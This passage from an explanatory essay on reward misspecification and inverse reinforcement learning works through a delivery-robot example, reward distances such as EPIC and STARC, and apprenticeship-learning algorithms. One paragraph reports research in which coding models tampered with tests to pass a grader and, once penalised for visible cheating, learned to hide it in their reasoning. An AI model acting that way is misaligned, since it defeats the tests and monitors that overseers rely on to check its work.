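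$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)}{\sum_b \exp(Q(s,b)/\alpha)}.$$

The Q-values in this formula include future bonuses, but at the junction they are the ordinary ones, since the robot has no other choice to make later. This gives the following chances of crossing the flower bed:

| $\alpha$ | $c = 0$ | $c = 0.89$ | $c = 0.91$ | $c = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 50.2% | 49.8% | 1.6% |
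| 0.1 | 99.99% | 52.5% | 47.5% | about 0 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 73% | 27% | about 0 |

With $\alpha = 1$, the difference between 0.89 and 0.91 almost vanishes. Xu proves that, in general, if no reward changes by more than $e$, the probability of any action changes by at most $e/(2\alpha(1-\gamma))$. The proof uses the earlier bound on Q-values, which still holds with the bonus, and the fact that the exponential formula turns small differences in Q-values into small differences in probability. The bound grows as $\alpha$ shrinks, and in the bottom row of the table the change is already close to a jump.

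The last column shows a drawback of smoothing. With $c = 5$ the path is better by a wide margin, yet the robot with $\alpha = 1$ still tramples the flowers on about one trip in 61. Xu warns of a similar problem in language models, where a randomised policy keeps some probability on answers that are subtly wrong but score nearly as well as the right one. I think the first column matters more, because smoothing doesn't correct an omission. A robot whose designer forgot the flowers still crosses them on 71% of its trips.

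Developers of language models often use a related penalty for moving away from the model they started with. Xu points out that this also breaks ties between equally rewarded behaviours in favour of whatever the earlier model tended to do.

### Do language models jump?

In one set of experiments, Xu tested the theory on a 72-billion-parameter model that handles text and images. The model was trained on three kinds of prompt, covering safety, human values and general tasks, with a separate reward model (a network that scores answers) for each. Two versions were trained on the same data in the same proportions, with only a slight change to the safety reward, yet their scores differed considerably across a range of safety and values benchmarks that were unlike the training data. A third version used the same rewards as the first but left out about 200 prompts that human annotators had struggled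 to classify as safe or unsafe, and it also turned out quite different.

These results are consistent with a jump but do not establish one. The theorem is about the size of the effect relative to the size of the change, and Xu doesn't say how large the "slight" modification was. Xu notes that noise in training makes runs differ, so some of the gap between two models might have appeared even with identical rewards. Removing prompts changes the data as well as any effective reward. In an appendix on limitations, Xu acknowledges that the theory has yet to be tested systematically.

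The rest of the evidence in *The Policy Cliff* is Xu's reinterpretation of other people's findings. In one, OpenAI trained models on coding tasks with a grader that checked only whether the tests passed, and attempts to cheat by tampering with the tests rose to nearly 80%. When OpenAI also penalised any cheating that showed in the models' written reasoning, the models learned to cheat without mentioning it. Xu interprets this as a jump from one strategy to another. But Xu concedes that a penalty for getting caught is not obviously a small change, and we can explain the outcome without a theory of jumps, because undetected cheating was still rewarded.

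In a better example, researchers gave a model a reward of 1 for a correct answer and subtracted 0.0003 for every token (a word or piece of a word) by which it missed a requested length. The model learned to keep to the length without losing accuracy. Xu presents the penalty as a tie-breaker, a small term that selects among equally correct answers. But the penalty isn't always small, since an answer that is 1,000 tokens too long loses 0.3, almost a third of the reward for being right.

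Xu also cites models that got better at mathematics and worse at following instructions after training that rewarded only correct answers. One of them went from 14% to 28% correct, while the share of its answers that met all the user's constraints fell from 16% to 10%. That is an omission of the kind that sends the robot through the flowers, and a designer would have to fix it in the same way. (The sudden drops that Pan and colleagues found are different again, since their written rewards stayed fixed while the networks grew.)

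### How much can a small change cost?

Behaviour can change abruptly without an abrupt change in value. As the designer raises $c$ from zero, the value of the best route falls steadily from 9 to 8.1, and then stays at 8.1. The robot switches routes at $c = 0.9$, where the two routes have the same value, so it loses nothing by switching.

This holds for any MDP. Take two reward functions that differ by at most $e$ on every step. Under a fixed policy, the difference in discounted total is at most $e + \gamma e + \gamma^2 e + \dots$, which adds up to $e/(1-\gamma)$. Now let $\pi_1$ be the best policy for the first reward and $\pi_2$ the best for the second, and write $V_1$ and $V_2$ for value under each. Then

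$$V_1^{\pi_1} \;\le\; V_2^{\pi_1} + \frac{e}{1-\gamma} \;\le\; V_2^{\pi_2} + \frac{e}{1-\gamma} \;\le\; V_1^{\pi_2} + \frac{2e}{1-\gamma}.$$

Each of the outer steps replaces one reward with the other, which changes the value by at most $e/(1-\gamma)$. The middle step holds because $\pi_2$ is optimal under the second reward. So optimising the wrong one of two similar rewards leads to a regret of at most $2e/(1-\gamma)$, however much the two policies differ.

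For penalties of 0.89 and 0.91, the bound is 0.4 and the actual regret under the written reward is 0.01. Under the people's own reward, with $c = 5$, the same switch from path to bed gives a regret of 4.1. The bound doesn't rule this out, because 0.89 and 5 are not close together. With 0.91 the robot behaves perfectly, but only because its designer was lucky that the number fell above 0.9. The reward is still wrong by 4.09. The harm comes from the gap between the written reward and the intended objective, and the jump only determines when that gap shows up in the robot's behaviour.

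A very small error can still do great harm when the discount factor is close to 1, because the bound contains $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 for a discount factor of 0.9 but 1,000 for 0.999. Suppose the robot can also wait at the junction and is mistakenly given 0.01 for each step that it waits. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting forever is worth 0.1 and the robot ignores it. With 0.999, waiting forever is worth 10, while going round by the path is worth 9.98, so the robot waits forever and never makes the delivery. An error is therefore small only if it is small compared with $1-\gamma$, and a designer of an agent with a long horizon should carefully check any reward that the agent can collect on every step.

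### Bonuses that cancel

A progress bonus like the one that sent the bicycle round in circles changes the agent's final behaviour. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) presents potential shaping, a form of bonus that leaves the final behaviour unchanged.

Give every state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, add the discounted potential of the new state and subtract the potential of the old one:

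$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

(The reward here may depend on the state where the step lands, as well as on the state and action before it.) Over a trajectory of $T$ steps the bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Each potential between the first and last states appears twice, with a plus sign on arrival and a minus sign on departure, and after discounting the two cancel exactly. If the task ends in a state with a potential of zero, or never ends, the term with $s_T$ disappears too. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and the agent can't affect it because it doesn't choose where it starts. Every policy gains or loses the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

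The new rewards can look perverse. Suppose the middle of the flower bed has a potential of 100 and every other state has a potential of 0. With $c = 5$, driving onto the flowers earns $-5 + 90 = 85$, and leaving them for the depot earns $10 - 100 = -90$. The bed route is worth $85 - 0.9 \times 90 = 4$, the same as before, and the robot still takes the path.

A potential also fixes the progress bonus that made the robot shuttle back and forth along the path forever. Suppose the potential is 0 at the junction, 4 at the first point on the path, 8 at the second and 0 at the depot. The robot then gets a bonus of 3.6 for its first step forward and 3.2 for its second, but loses 4.4 if it steps back from the second point to the first. If it shuttles forever, its discounted bonuses add up to exactly 0, while delivering the parcel is still worth 8.1. Ng and colleagues trace well-known failures of shaping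 to bonuses that do not come from a potential, and they give methods for building potentials from distances and subgoals.

The condition on final states is easy to overlook. A designer might well give the depot a high potential, say 100, since that is where the robot should go. The bed route reaches it a step sooner, so its bonus is $0.81 \times 100$, against $0.729 \times 100$ for the path. The totals become 85 for the bed and 81 for the path, so the robot crosses the flowers. The effect of adding a constant to every step's reward also depends on whether the task ends. In a task that never ends, it is equivalent to giving all states the same potential, and doesn't change which behaviour is best. In the park, where the task ends at the depot, it favours the longer route.

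Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that no other added reward is safe unless the designer knows more about the MDP. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* states more precisely that for any bonus that does not come from a potential, there are a reward function and transition probabilities for which adding the bonus leaves none of the old optimal policies optimal.

### When do two rewards rank every policy alike?

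Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number is another harmless change, since it multiplies every policy's value by that number. Rewards can also differ without changing behaviour when an action's result depends partly on chance. Suppose a robot with slippery wheels chooses "path" and slides into the flowers one time in ten. One designer gives −5 for sliding and 0 for staying on the path. Another gives +40 for sliding and −5 for staying on the path. Both average −0.5. The robot cannot influence whether it slips once it has chosen, so only the average affects its decisions, and the two rewards lead to the same ones.

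Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) call this S′-redistribution in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. It covers any change that moves reward between an action's possible next states while keeping the expected reward the same, and any change to the reward for transitions that never happen. Unlike potential shaping, it depends on the transition probabilities. If the wheels wear down and the robot slips half the time, the first designer's reward averages −2.5 and the second's +17.5.

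Two reward functions rank all policies in the same order if and only if one can be turned into the other by some combination of potential shaping, redistribution over next states and multiplication by a positive number. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) states this theorem for MDPs with finitely many states and actions in which the agent can reach every state. So if a hand-written reward is unhackable on the set of all stochastic policies, and does not assign them all the same value, it must be the true reward changed only in these ways.

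We can apply the theorem to the park by choosing a convenient potential. Let $\Phi(s)$ be the value of each state to a robot that always takes the path: 8.1 at the junction, 9 and 10 along the path, 10 in the middle of the bed and 0 at the depot. The first step on the path then earns $0 + 0.9 \times 9 - 8.1 = 0$, and the steps after it also earn 0. The first step onto the bed earns

$$-c + 0.9 \times 10 - 8.1 = 0.9 - c,$$

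and the step off it earns 0. The entire reward function has shrunk to the single number $0.9 - c$. Since multiplying by a positive number changes nothing, only the sign of this number matters. Penalties of 0.91 and 5,000 are the same reward in disguise, and penalties of 0.89 and 0.91 are opposites.

The same reduction works on a larger scale. In an MDP with 5 states and 2 actions, a reward function that also depends on the next state consists of 50 numbers. Ignoring differences due to shaping and redistribution reduces these 50 dimensions to 5, one for each state, because all that matters in each state is how much better or worse the second action is than the first.

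Rewards that merely share their best policies can differ much more. The paper on invariance by Skalse and colleagues gives the exact condition. Two reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$ have the same optimal policies if some function $\Psi$ of the state satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_2(s,a,S') + \gamma\,\Psi(S')\big] \le \Psi(s)$$

for every state and action, with equality exactly for the actions that are optimal under $R_1$. Here $\Psi$ is the value function of the new reward. We may give every state any value we like, as long as the right actions attain it and all others fall short, by however much. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out what follows for inference: watching an optimal policy cannot tell such rewards apart.

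The lawn is a third route, with a true penalty of 3 compared with 5 for the flower bed. If a designer swaps the two penalties, the robot still takes the path. But if the path floods, the robot crosses the flowers instead of the lawn. A reward that ranks all policies correctly is also safer if training may stop short of the best one.

### Measuring how far apart two rewards are

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues show that the numerical distance between two reward functions can be a very misleading guide to how they rank policies. Suppose we measure that distance by adding up the squared differences between their values and taking the square root. By this measure, $0.001R$ and $-0.001R$ are almost identical, yet they rank all policies in opposite orders (unless $R$ ranks them all equally). Meanwhile, $R$ and $1{,}000R$ are far apart but rank all policies in the same order.

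*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* proposes a distance called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first removes any potential shaping by computing, for each transition,

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are states and an action drawn independently at random. If someone has raised the potential of $s$, the reward for leaving $s$ has gone down, but so has the average reward for leaving $s$, which the formula subtracts. A potential on $s'$ cancels in the same way, and the last term takes care of constants. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two cleaned-up rewards over a chosen spread of transitions, and the distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. It is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling, and 1 for exact opposites.

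EPIC's formula does not use the transition probabilities, so it can detect differences between rewards that do not affect behaviour in one particular environment. The paper compares two rewards on a grid of nine squares, one of which has a "cliff" with a penalty of 4. If every move succeeds, both rewards lead to the same best route, so a test without slipping would find no difference. If the agent may slip, the reward with the cliff makes it better to accept a penalty of 1 and walk further from the edge. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27.

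The distance also predicted how well trained agents would perform. In a simulated maze, agents trained on two learned rewards with distances of 0.04 and 0.07 from the true reward did about as well as agents trained on the true reward, even after the researchers moved the wall. Agents trained on two other learned rewards, with distances of 0.57 and 0.78, did far worse.

The choice of transitions matters, however. The researchers built a reward, Mirage, that was correct everywhere except at one remote spot, where it gave a higher reward than the real goal. Its distance from the true reward was only 0.017 on a random agent's movements and practically 0 on an expert's, because neither agent went near the spot. Training on Mirage produced one of the worst agents in the study. The distance was 0.40 on a mixture of random and expert movements, which got round the wall and then wandered. *Dynamics-Aware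 Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC also evaluates a learned reward on transitions unlike any in its training data, where its values may be meaningless.

EPIC has a regret bound that applies if the chosen transitions cover those that the two optimal policies use. The regret of optimising one reward instead of the other is then at most a constant times the EPIC distance times the overall size of the reward function. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues object to the last factor, because a reward function can contain large numbers while the policies differ very little in value. The reward functions with penalties of 0.89 and 0.91 share the 10 for reaching the depot and nearly everything else, so their EPIC distance is close to 0, yet their optimal policies take opposite routes.

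Their alternative, STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), is a family of distances for a known environment. To compute one, remove both shaping and redistribution from each reward, divide what remains by its size, and measure how far apart the results are. One way of doing the first step is to pick any policy and use its values as the potential, as we did with the always-path robot. For the park with a lawn, this leaves two numbers, one for the bed and one for the lawn:

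| Penalties (bed, lawn) | After removing shaping | Scaled to length 1 | Distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 3 (true) | −4.1, −2.1 | −0.89, −0.46 | 0 |
| 41.9 and 21.9 | −41, −21 | −0.89, −0.46 | 0 |
| 5 and 5 | −4.1, −4.1 | −0.71, −0.71 | 0.31 |
| 0 and 0 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.71, 0.71 | 1.98 |

The largest possible distance here is 2. Raising the penalties by 36.9 and 18.9 has no effect, while omitting both produces almost the reverse of the true reward. Each row is a direction in the plane, and its distance from the true reward depends only on the angle between the two. That angle is 18 degrees for the third row and 162 degrees for the last.

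STARC distances have a regret bound that covers every pair of policies, including ones that are far from optimal. Suppose that an agent moves from policy $\pi_1$ to policy $\pi_2$ and loses nothing by the second reward, so that $J_2(\pi_2) \ge J_2(\pi_1)$. Its loss by the first reward then satisfies

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \;\le\; U \cdot \Big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\Big) \cdot d(R_1, R_2).$$

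The constant $U$ depends on the environment and the choice of STARC distance, but not on the two rewards. The factor in brackets is the gap between the best and worst policies under the first reward, so the bound limits the loss as a fraction of that gap. In the third row of the table, a robot can go from the lawn to the bed without losing any written reward, but it loses 2 under the true reward, out of a range of 4.1.

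STARC also gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss. For any two rewards, some policy change that doesn't lower the return under one reward lowers it under the other by at least a fixed fraction of that other reward's range of returns times the STARC distance. A small STARC distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss, and any other distance with both guarantees must agree with STARC up to constant factors. EPIC cannot give the lower bound, and neither can any other distance that ignores the environment. If every action sends the agent to a random state, all policies are equally good and there is no regret, whatever the rewards.

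Measuring loss as a share of the range has odd consequences. In the park without the lawn, the STARC distance between penalties of 0.89 and 0.91 is 2, the maximum, because the wrong route loses 0.01, which is the whole range. If the robot can also stand still at the junction for a reward of 0, the worst policy is to stand there forever, the range grows to about 8.1, and the distance between the same two penalties drops to about 0.02. Skalse and colleagues defend the share as the relevant quantity because the absolute loss depends on an arbitrary choice of units. That is fair as a general policy, but a designer who knows that a delivery is worth 10 also knows that 0.01 is negligible, and would do better with the simple bound of $2e/(1-\gamma)$.

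In experiments, STARC distances tracked regret moderately better than EPIC did. Skalse and colleagues generated random MDPs with 32 states and 4 actions, compared 49,152 pairs of rewards, and checked how well 223 different measures correlated with the regret between optimal policies. The correlation was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for the STARC distance most like it. The way size was measured mattered a good deal, since one variant of EPIC that measured it differently had a correlation of only 0.05. In a simulated robot arm, they had to estimate the distance from samples. A reward that differed from the true one only by shaping should have had a distance of 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimate for the negative of the true reward was 1.71. The estimates could still rank candidates, but a reader couldn't have told from the 0.90 that the shaped reward was equivalent to the true one.

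All these distances also need the true reward as one of their two inputs. Researchers have it when they build a benchmark, but the designer of a real delivery robot would have no need to compare rewards if the true one were available. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* suggests learning several rewards by different methods or from different data, grouping them by distance, and putting more trust in the larger groups. This works only to the extent that the methods make different mistakes.

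## How did the first methods infer a reward from an expert?

In the easiest version of the inverse problem, the learner is given what the expert would do in every state and where every action leads, but not the reward. For this case, Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterises all the reward functions that make the expert's policy optimal.

### The test a reward has to pass

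Ng and Russell attach rewards to states instead of steps, which shortens the algebra. With $N$ states, a reward function is a list of $N$ numbers, the vector $R$. They number the actions in each state so that $a_1$ is always the expert's choice. In the park, $a_1$ means "path" at the junction and "forward" everywhere else. For each action $a$, the entry in row $s$ and column $s'$ of the matrix $P_a$ is the probability that $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$.

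The value of a state to the expert is its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever $a_1$ leads:

$$V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R.$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The inverse exists whenever $\gamma$ is below 1. It equals $I + \gamma P_{a_1} + \gamma^2 P_{a_1}^2 + \dots$, so its entries are the discounted numbers of visits the expert will make to each state.

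The policy is optimal exactly when the expert can never gain by taking a different action for one step and then going back to $a_1$. The reward of the present state is the same whatever she does, so only the value of the next state matters. We therefore need $P_{a_1}V$ to be at least as large as $P_a V$ in every row, for every other action $a$. Substituting for $V$ gives Ng and Russell's condition, which Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, derive in the same way:

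$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0 \qquad \text{for every } a \ne a_1.$$

In the park, the junction is the only state with a choice, so the condition is a single inequality. Write $R_B$ for the reward in the flower bed, $R_1$ and $R_2$ for the two points on the path, and $R_D$ for the depot. The path leads to a state worth $R_1 + 0.9R_2 + 0.81R_D$ and the bed to one worth $R_B + 0.9R_D$, so the gardener's choice is optimal if

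$$R_1 + 0.9R_2 - R_B - 0.09R_D \ge 0.$$

With a reward of 10 at the depot, $-c$ in the bed and 0 on the path, this means that $c$ is at least 0.9, as before. But a learner that doesn't know about the 10 has many more candidate rewards. A penalty of 1 in the flower bed, with 0 everywhere else, passes. So does a penalty of 10 for reaching the depot, since a gardener who disliked the depot would take the longer route to delay getting there. $R = 0$ always passes, because it makes every policy optimal.

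We could try to exclude $R = 0$ by requiring the expert's policy to be the only optimal one, which makes the inequality strict. Vaidyanath's review *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains why this achieves little: rewards as close to zero as we like still pass. A penalty of a millionth for the flowers makes the path the only optimal route. (Fischer (2012), in a report also titled *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, says that the non-strict condition already makes the policy the unique optimum, but $R = 0$ is a counterexample.)

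### Picking one reward from the many that pass

The condition is linear in $R$, so a computer can search the rewards that pass it by linear programming, a standard and fast way to maximise a quantity subject to linear inequalities. Ng and Russell had to decide what to maximise. They chose

$$\sum_{s} \min_{a \ne a_1} \Big[\big(P_{a_1}(s) - P_a(s)\big)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R\Big] \;-\; \lambda \sum_s |R(s)|,$$

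where $P_a(s)$ is row $s$ of $P_a$. The first sum is the margin by which the expert's action beats the next best one, added up over all states. The second penalises large rewards, and tends to leave only a few states with any reward at all. No reward may exceed a fixed size $R_{\max}$, because otherwise doubling every reward would double the margin without limit.

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Above a critical value, the best solution is $R = 0$. Just below it, the program gives the simplest reward that isn't zero everywhere, which is the one Ng and Russell recommend. With $R_{\max} = 10$, we can work out every solution for the park by hand:

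| $\lambda$ | Flower bed | First point on path | Second point on path | Depot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.09 | −10 | 10 | 10 | −10 |
| 0.09 to 0.9 | −10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 to 1 | −10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| above 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every row accounts for the gardener's choice, but none includes a reward for delivering the parcel. The program only compares what she did with what she could have done instead, and both routes led to the depot. If the robot could also have stopped anywhere along the way, the first three rows would fail the condition, because under those rewards she would have kept the robot at the first point on the path forever.

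Ng and Russell also prefer large margins and small rewards, and call these preferences natural heuristics. The gardener's behaviour is no evidence for either. Someone who cared only slightly about flowers would behave just as she did, and the program would still give the flowers the largest penalty allowed.

The heuristics work better where the expert has more choices to make. Ng and Russell tried them on small discrete problems and on continuous ones. The Gradient reproduces plots from a case with a single rewarded state, in which the estimated reward became simpler as the penalty rose. Zhu and colleagues ran the program on a grid of 16 by 16 squares, with five actions and a 10% chance that a move went in a random direction. They gave it the complete optimal policy. The calculation took 1.65 seconds, and the recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one, where 1 means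 the same direction and a random guess scores about 0. The best policy under this reward agreed with the expert's in 94% of the squares. The other 6% are presumably ties, because the program requires the expert's action to be optimal everywhere.

A table with one reward per state is impossible when there are infinitely many states, and the expert's complete policy is rarely available. Ng and Russell's later algorithms therefore represent the reward as a weighted sum of known features, which are quantities computed from the state, such as a car's speed. The last of these algorithms needs only recorded trajectories and a simulator. It looks for weights that give the expert a higher value than a randomly chosen policy, computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list of comparison policies, and looks for new weights. According to Fischer, when the expert's value is lower than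 a comparison policy's, the algorithm counts the difference double, a factor that Ng and Russell chose heuristically. The loop runs until the user is satisfied with the reward, and Ng and Russell gave no guarantee about how good the resulting policy would be.

### Matching what the expert collects

Abbeel and Ng provided a guarantee in 2004 by changing the goal from recovering the expert's reward to finding a policy that performs as well as the expert under that reward.

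Suppose the true reward is $R(s) = w^* \cdot \phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ lists $k$ known features, each between 0 and 1, and $w^*$ lists their unknown weights. The feature expectations of a policy are the discounted amounts of each feature that it collects on average:

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\right], \qquad \text{so the value of } \pi \text{ is } w^* \cdot \mu(\pi).$$

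The park example needs two features, trampling and arriving. Features can describe steps as well as states, so we return to the original timing. The bed route has feature expectations of (1, 0.9), because the robot tramples at once and arrives one step later. The path has (0, 0.81). With weights of $-5$ and 10, the routes have the same values as before, 4 and 8.1.

A policy that matches the expert's feature expectations must have the same value as the expert's, whatever the weights are. If the match is only approximate, with $\mu(\pi)$ at a distance of at most $\epsilon$ from the expert's $\mu_E$, then

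$$\big|w^* \cdot \mu(\pi) - w^* \cdot \mu_E\big| \;\le\; \|w^*\|\, \|\mu(\pi) - \mu_E\| \;\le\; \epsilon.$$

The first inequality holds because the dot product of two vectors is never more than the product of their lengths. The second follows from Abbeel and Ng's assumption that the absolute values of the true weights add up to at most 1, which only sets the scale of the reward.

Suppose a robot takes the path on nine trips out of ten and the bed on the tenth. Its feature expectations are (0.1, 0.819), about 0.1 away from the gardener's. The weights $-5$ and 10 have a length of 11.2, so the robot can lose at most 0.1 × 11.2 = 1.12 in reward, and it actually loses 0.41.

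The algorithm that finds a matching policy has four steps:

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. Stop if this margin is at most $\epsilon$.
4. Otherwise, compute the best policy for these weights by ordinary reinforcement learning, add it to the collection, and go back to step 2.

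When the algorithm stops, no weights of length 1 or less make the expert outscore every policy in the collection by more than $\epsilon$. That includes the true weights, so at least one of the policies is nearly as good as the expert's. A person can look through the policies and choose one, or the robot can pick one at random at the start of each trip, with probabilities that bring its average feature expectations within $\epsilon$ of the expert's.

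Step 2 requires solving a quadratic program, the same calculation that separates two groups of points with the widest possible gap. A simpler version, the projection method, keeps a running mix of the policies found so far and sets the weights to the expert's feature expectations minus the mix's. The next policy is the best one for those weights, so its feature expectations lie at least as far in the expert's direction as the expert's own. Moving the mix towards that policy therefore always brings the mix's feature expectations closer to the expert's.

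Suppose the park robot can also stand still at the junction, which has feature expectations of (0, 0), and that it starts with the bed route. The first weights are the gardener's feature expectations minus the robot's, (−1, −0.09). The weight on arriving is negative because the gardener arrives later than a robot that crosses the bed. Under these weights, the best policy is to stand still. The mix of the two policies closest to the gardener is now 40% bed and 60% standing still, with feature expectations of (0.40, 0.36). Subtracting these from the gardener's gives new weights of (−0.40, 0.45). The best policy is now the path, and the algorithm stops because the path matches the gardener exactly.

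If we rescale the final weights so that arriving earns 10, $c$ is 9, whereas the people's $c$ is 5. The policy is perfect even though the reward is wrong. Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm need not recover the true reward. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the "reward" in each round as a classifier that separates the expert from the policies found so far, which seems right.

The guarantee therefore covers only the environment in which the expert gave the demonstrations. On the ten-step detour, a robot that knew $c = 5$ crossed the bed, but one that reused $c = 9$ would stay on the path. So feature matching doesn't guarantee transfer to new situations, which was the main reason for learning a reward.

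### How many rounds and how many demonstrations?

Abbeel and Ng prove that both versions stop after at most

$$O\!\left(\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2 \epsilon^2} \log \frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\epsilon}\right)$$

rounds. In practice, the learner also has to estimate $\mu_E$ by averaging over the expert's trajectories. For the guarantee to hold with probability at least $1 - \delta$, it is enough to have

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2} \log \frac{2k}{\delta}$$

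trajectories. Neither number depends on how many states there are. The learner has to estimate only $k$ averages, and each converges at the usual rate for an average of bounded quantities.

The second bound is very conservative. With two features, a discount factor of 0.9, an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 and 95% confidence, it requires about 175,000 demonstrations. In the park, one demonstration is enough because nothing there is random.

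In *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019) reduced the number of rounds. They noticed that the projection method is essentially the Frank-Wolfe optimisation method from 1956, and added a known refinement that takes weight away from bad policies picked up in early rounds. The number of rounds then grows only with $\log(1/\epsilon)$, so halving the permitted error adds a fixed number of rounds instead of roughly quadrupling them.

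### A large grid and a simulated highway

Abbeel and Ng first tested the algorithm on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 regions. Each region had one feature, and about one region in ten carried a reward. Moves failed 30% of the time and sent the agent in a random direction. With only a few demonstrations, the algorithm came close to the expert's performance. Three methods that copied actions needed far more demonstrations. One repeated the expert's action in any square where it had seen her and moved at random elsewhere. The other two used one rule for each region, which was too crude to ever match her performance. The comparison favours feature matching, though, because the features fitted the true reward exactly and the learner knew all the transition probabilities.

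The other test was a driving simulator. The car travelled at a fixed 56 mph, faster than all the traffic, and could move between three lanes or onto the grass on either side. One of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them deliberately terrible. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds per style, with 15 features for the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car, and the researchers then picked a policy by inspection. The figures below are roughly shares of driving time:

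| Style | Colliding: driver | Colliding: learner | Right lane: driver | Right lane: learner | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.08 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 0.117 | 0.133 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.71 | 0.74 | −0.11 |
| Off the road on the right, returning to hit cars | 0.060 | 0.057 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
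| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 0.060 | 0.054 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Two minutes of driving were enough to reproduce every style, judging by eye. Abbeel and Ng could not score the policies against a true reward, because the drivers never wrote one down.

The weights on collisions also look sensible, but some of the others do not. For the driver who stayed in the middle lane, the right lane had a weight of −0.51 and the grass beside it only −0.02, though nothing in the demonstration suggests that this driver would rather be on the grass than in the right lane. The error is harmless while the middle lane is open, but a car that reused these weights when that lane was closed might well leave the road.

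### Doing better than the expert

A policy that matches the expert does nearly as well as the expert, but it can't do much better. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, removed this limit by assuming that the designer knows the sign of every weight. The designer defines each feature so that more of it is better, for example "flowers spared" instead of "flowers trampled". The weights are then positive or zero, and we can scale them to add up to 1.

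Syed and Schapire treat learning as a game between a player who chooses the policy, or a random mix $\psi$ of policies, and an opponent who chooses the weights to make the learner look as bad as possible beside the expert:

$$v^* = \max_{\psi}\, \min_{w}\, \big[\, w \cdot \mu(\psi) - w \cdot \mu_E \,\big].$$

The value $v^*$ is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the order of moves does not affect the value of such a game, so we can assume the opponent chooses the weights first. The learner then plays the best policy for those weights, which is at least as good as the expert's. If some policy collects more of every feature than the expert does, $v^*$ is positive, and the learner beats the expert whatever the true weights are.

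Suppose the gardener dawdles at the junction for one step and then drives over the flowers. Taking the path would deliver the parcel at the same time and spare the flowers, while crossing at once would deliver it sooner but trample them a step sooner. The solution of the game is to take the path on about 17% of trips and cross at once on the rest. For people with $c = 5$, this mix is worth 4.7, compared with 3.6 for the gardener's behavior. Always taking the path would be worth 8.1, but the learner can't rule out that people care only about speed. For the same reason, $v^*$ is zero if the gardener crosses the bed without dawdling, and the learner copies her.

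Their algorithm starts with equal weights on all features. In each round it computes the best policy for the current weights, then shifts weight from features on which that policy does well compared with the expert to those on which it does badly. At the end it mixes the policies from all rounds equally. The number of rounds grows with $\ln k$, instead of the $k \ln k$ in Abbeel and Ng's bound, which means about 64 times fewer rounds for 64 features. The number of rounds still grows with $1/\epsilon^2$, and Zahavy and colleagues point out that no algorithm of this type can improve on that.

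Syed and Schapire compared the two methods in their own driving simulator, with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road:

| Demonstrations | Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Times off the road per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| | Projection method | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| | Game method | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
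| | Projection method | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| | Game method | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| None | Game method | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The results with a bad expert and with no expert are identical, so the improvement came from the signs, which the designers wrote by hand. The signs are in effect part of a written reward, though they are much easier to get right than the weights. A designer who isn't sure of a sign can include both the feature and its negative, but then $v^*$ is always zero and the method goes back to copying the expert.

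### Known dynamics, good features and a consistent expert

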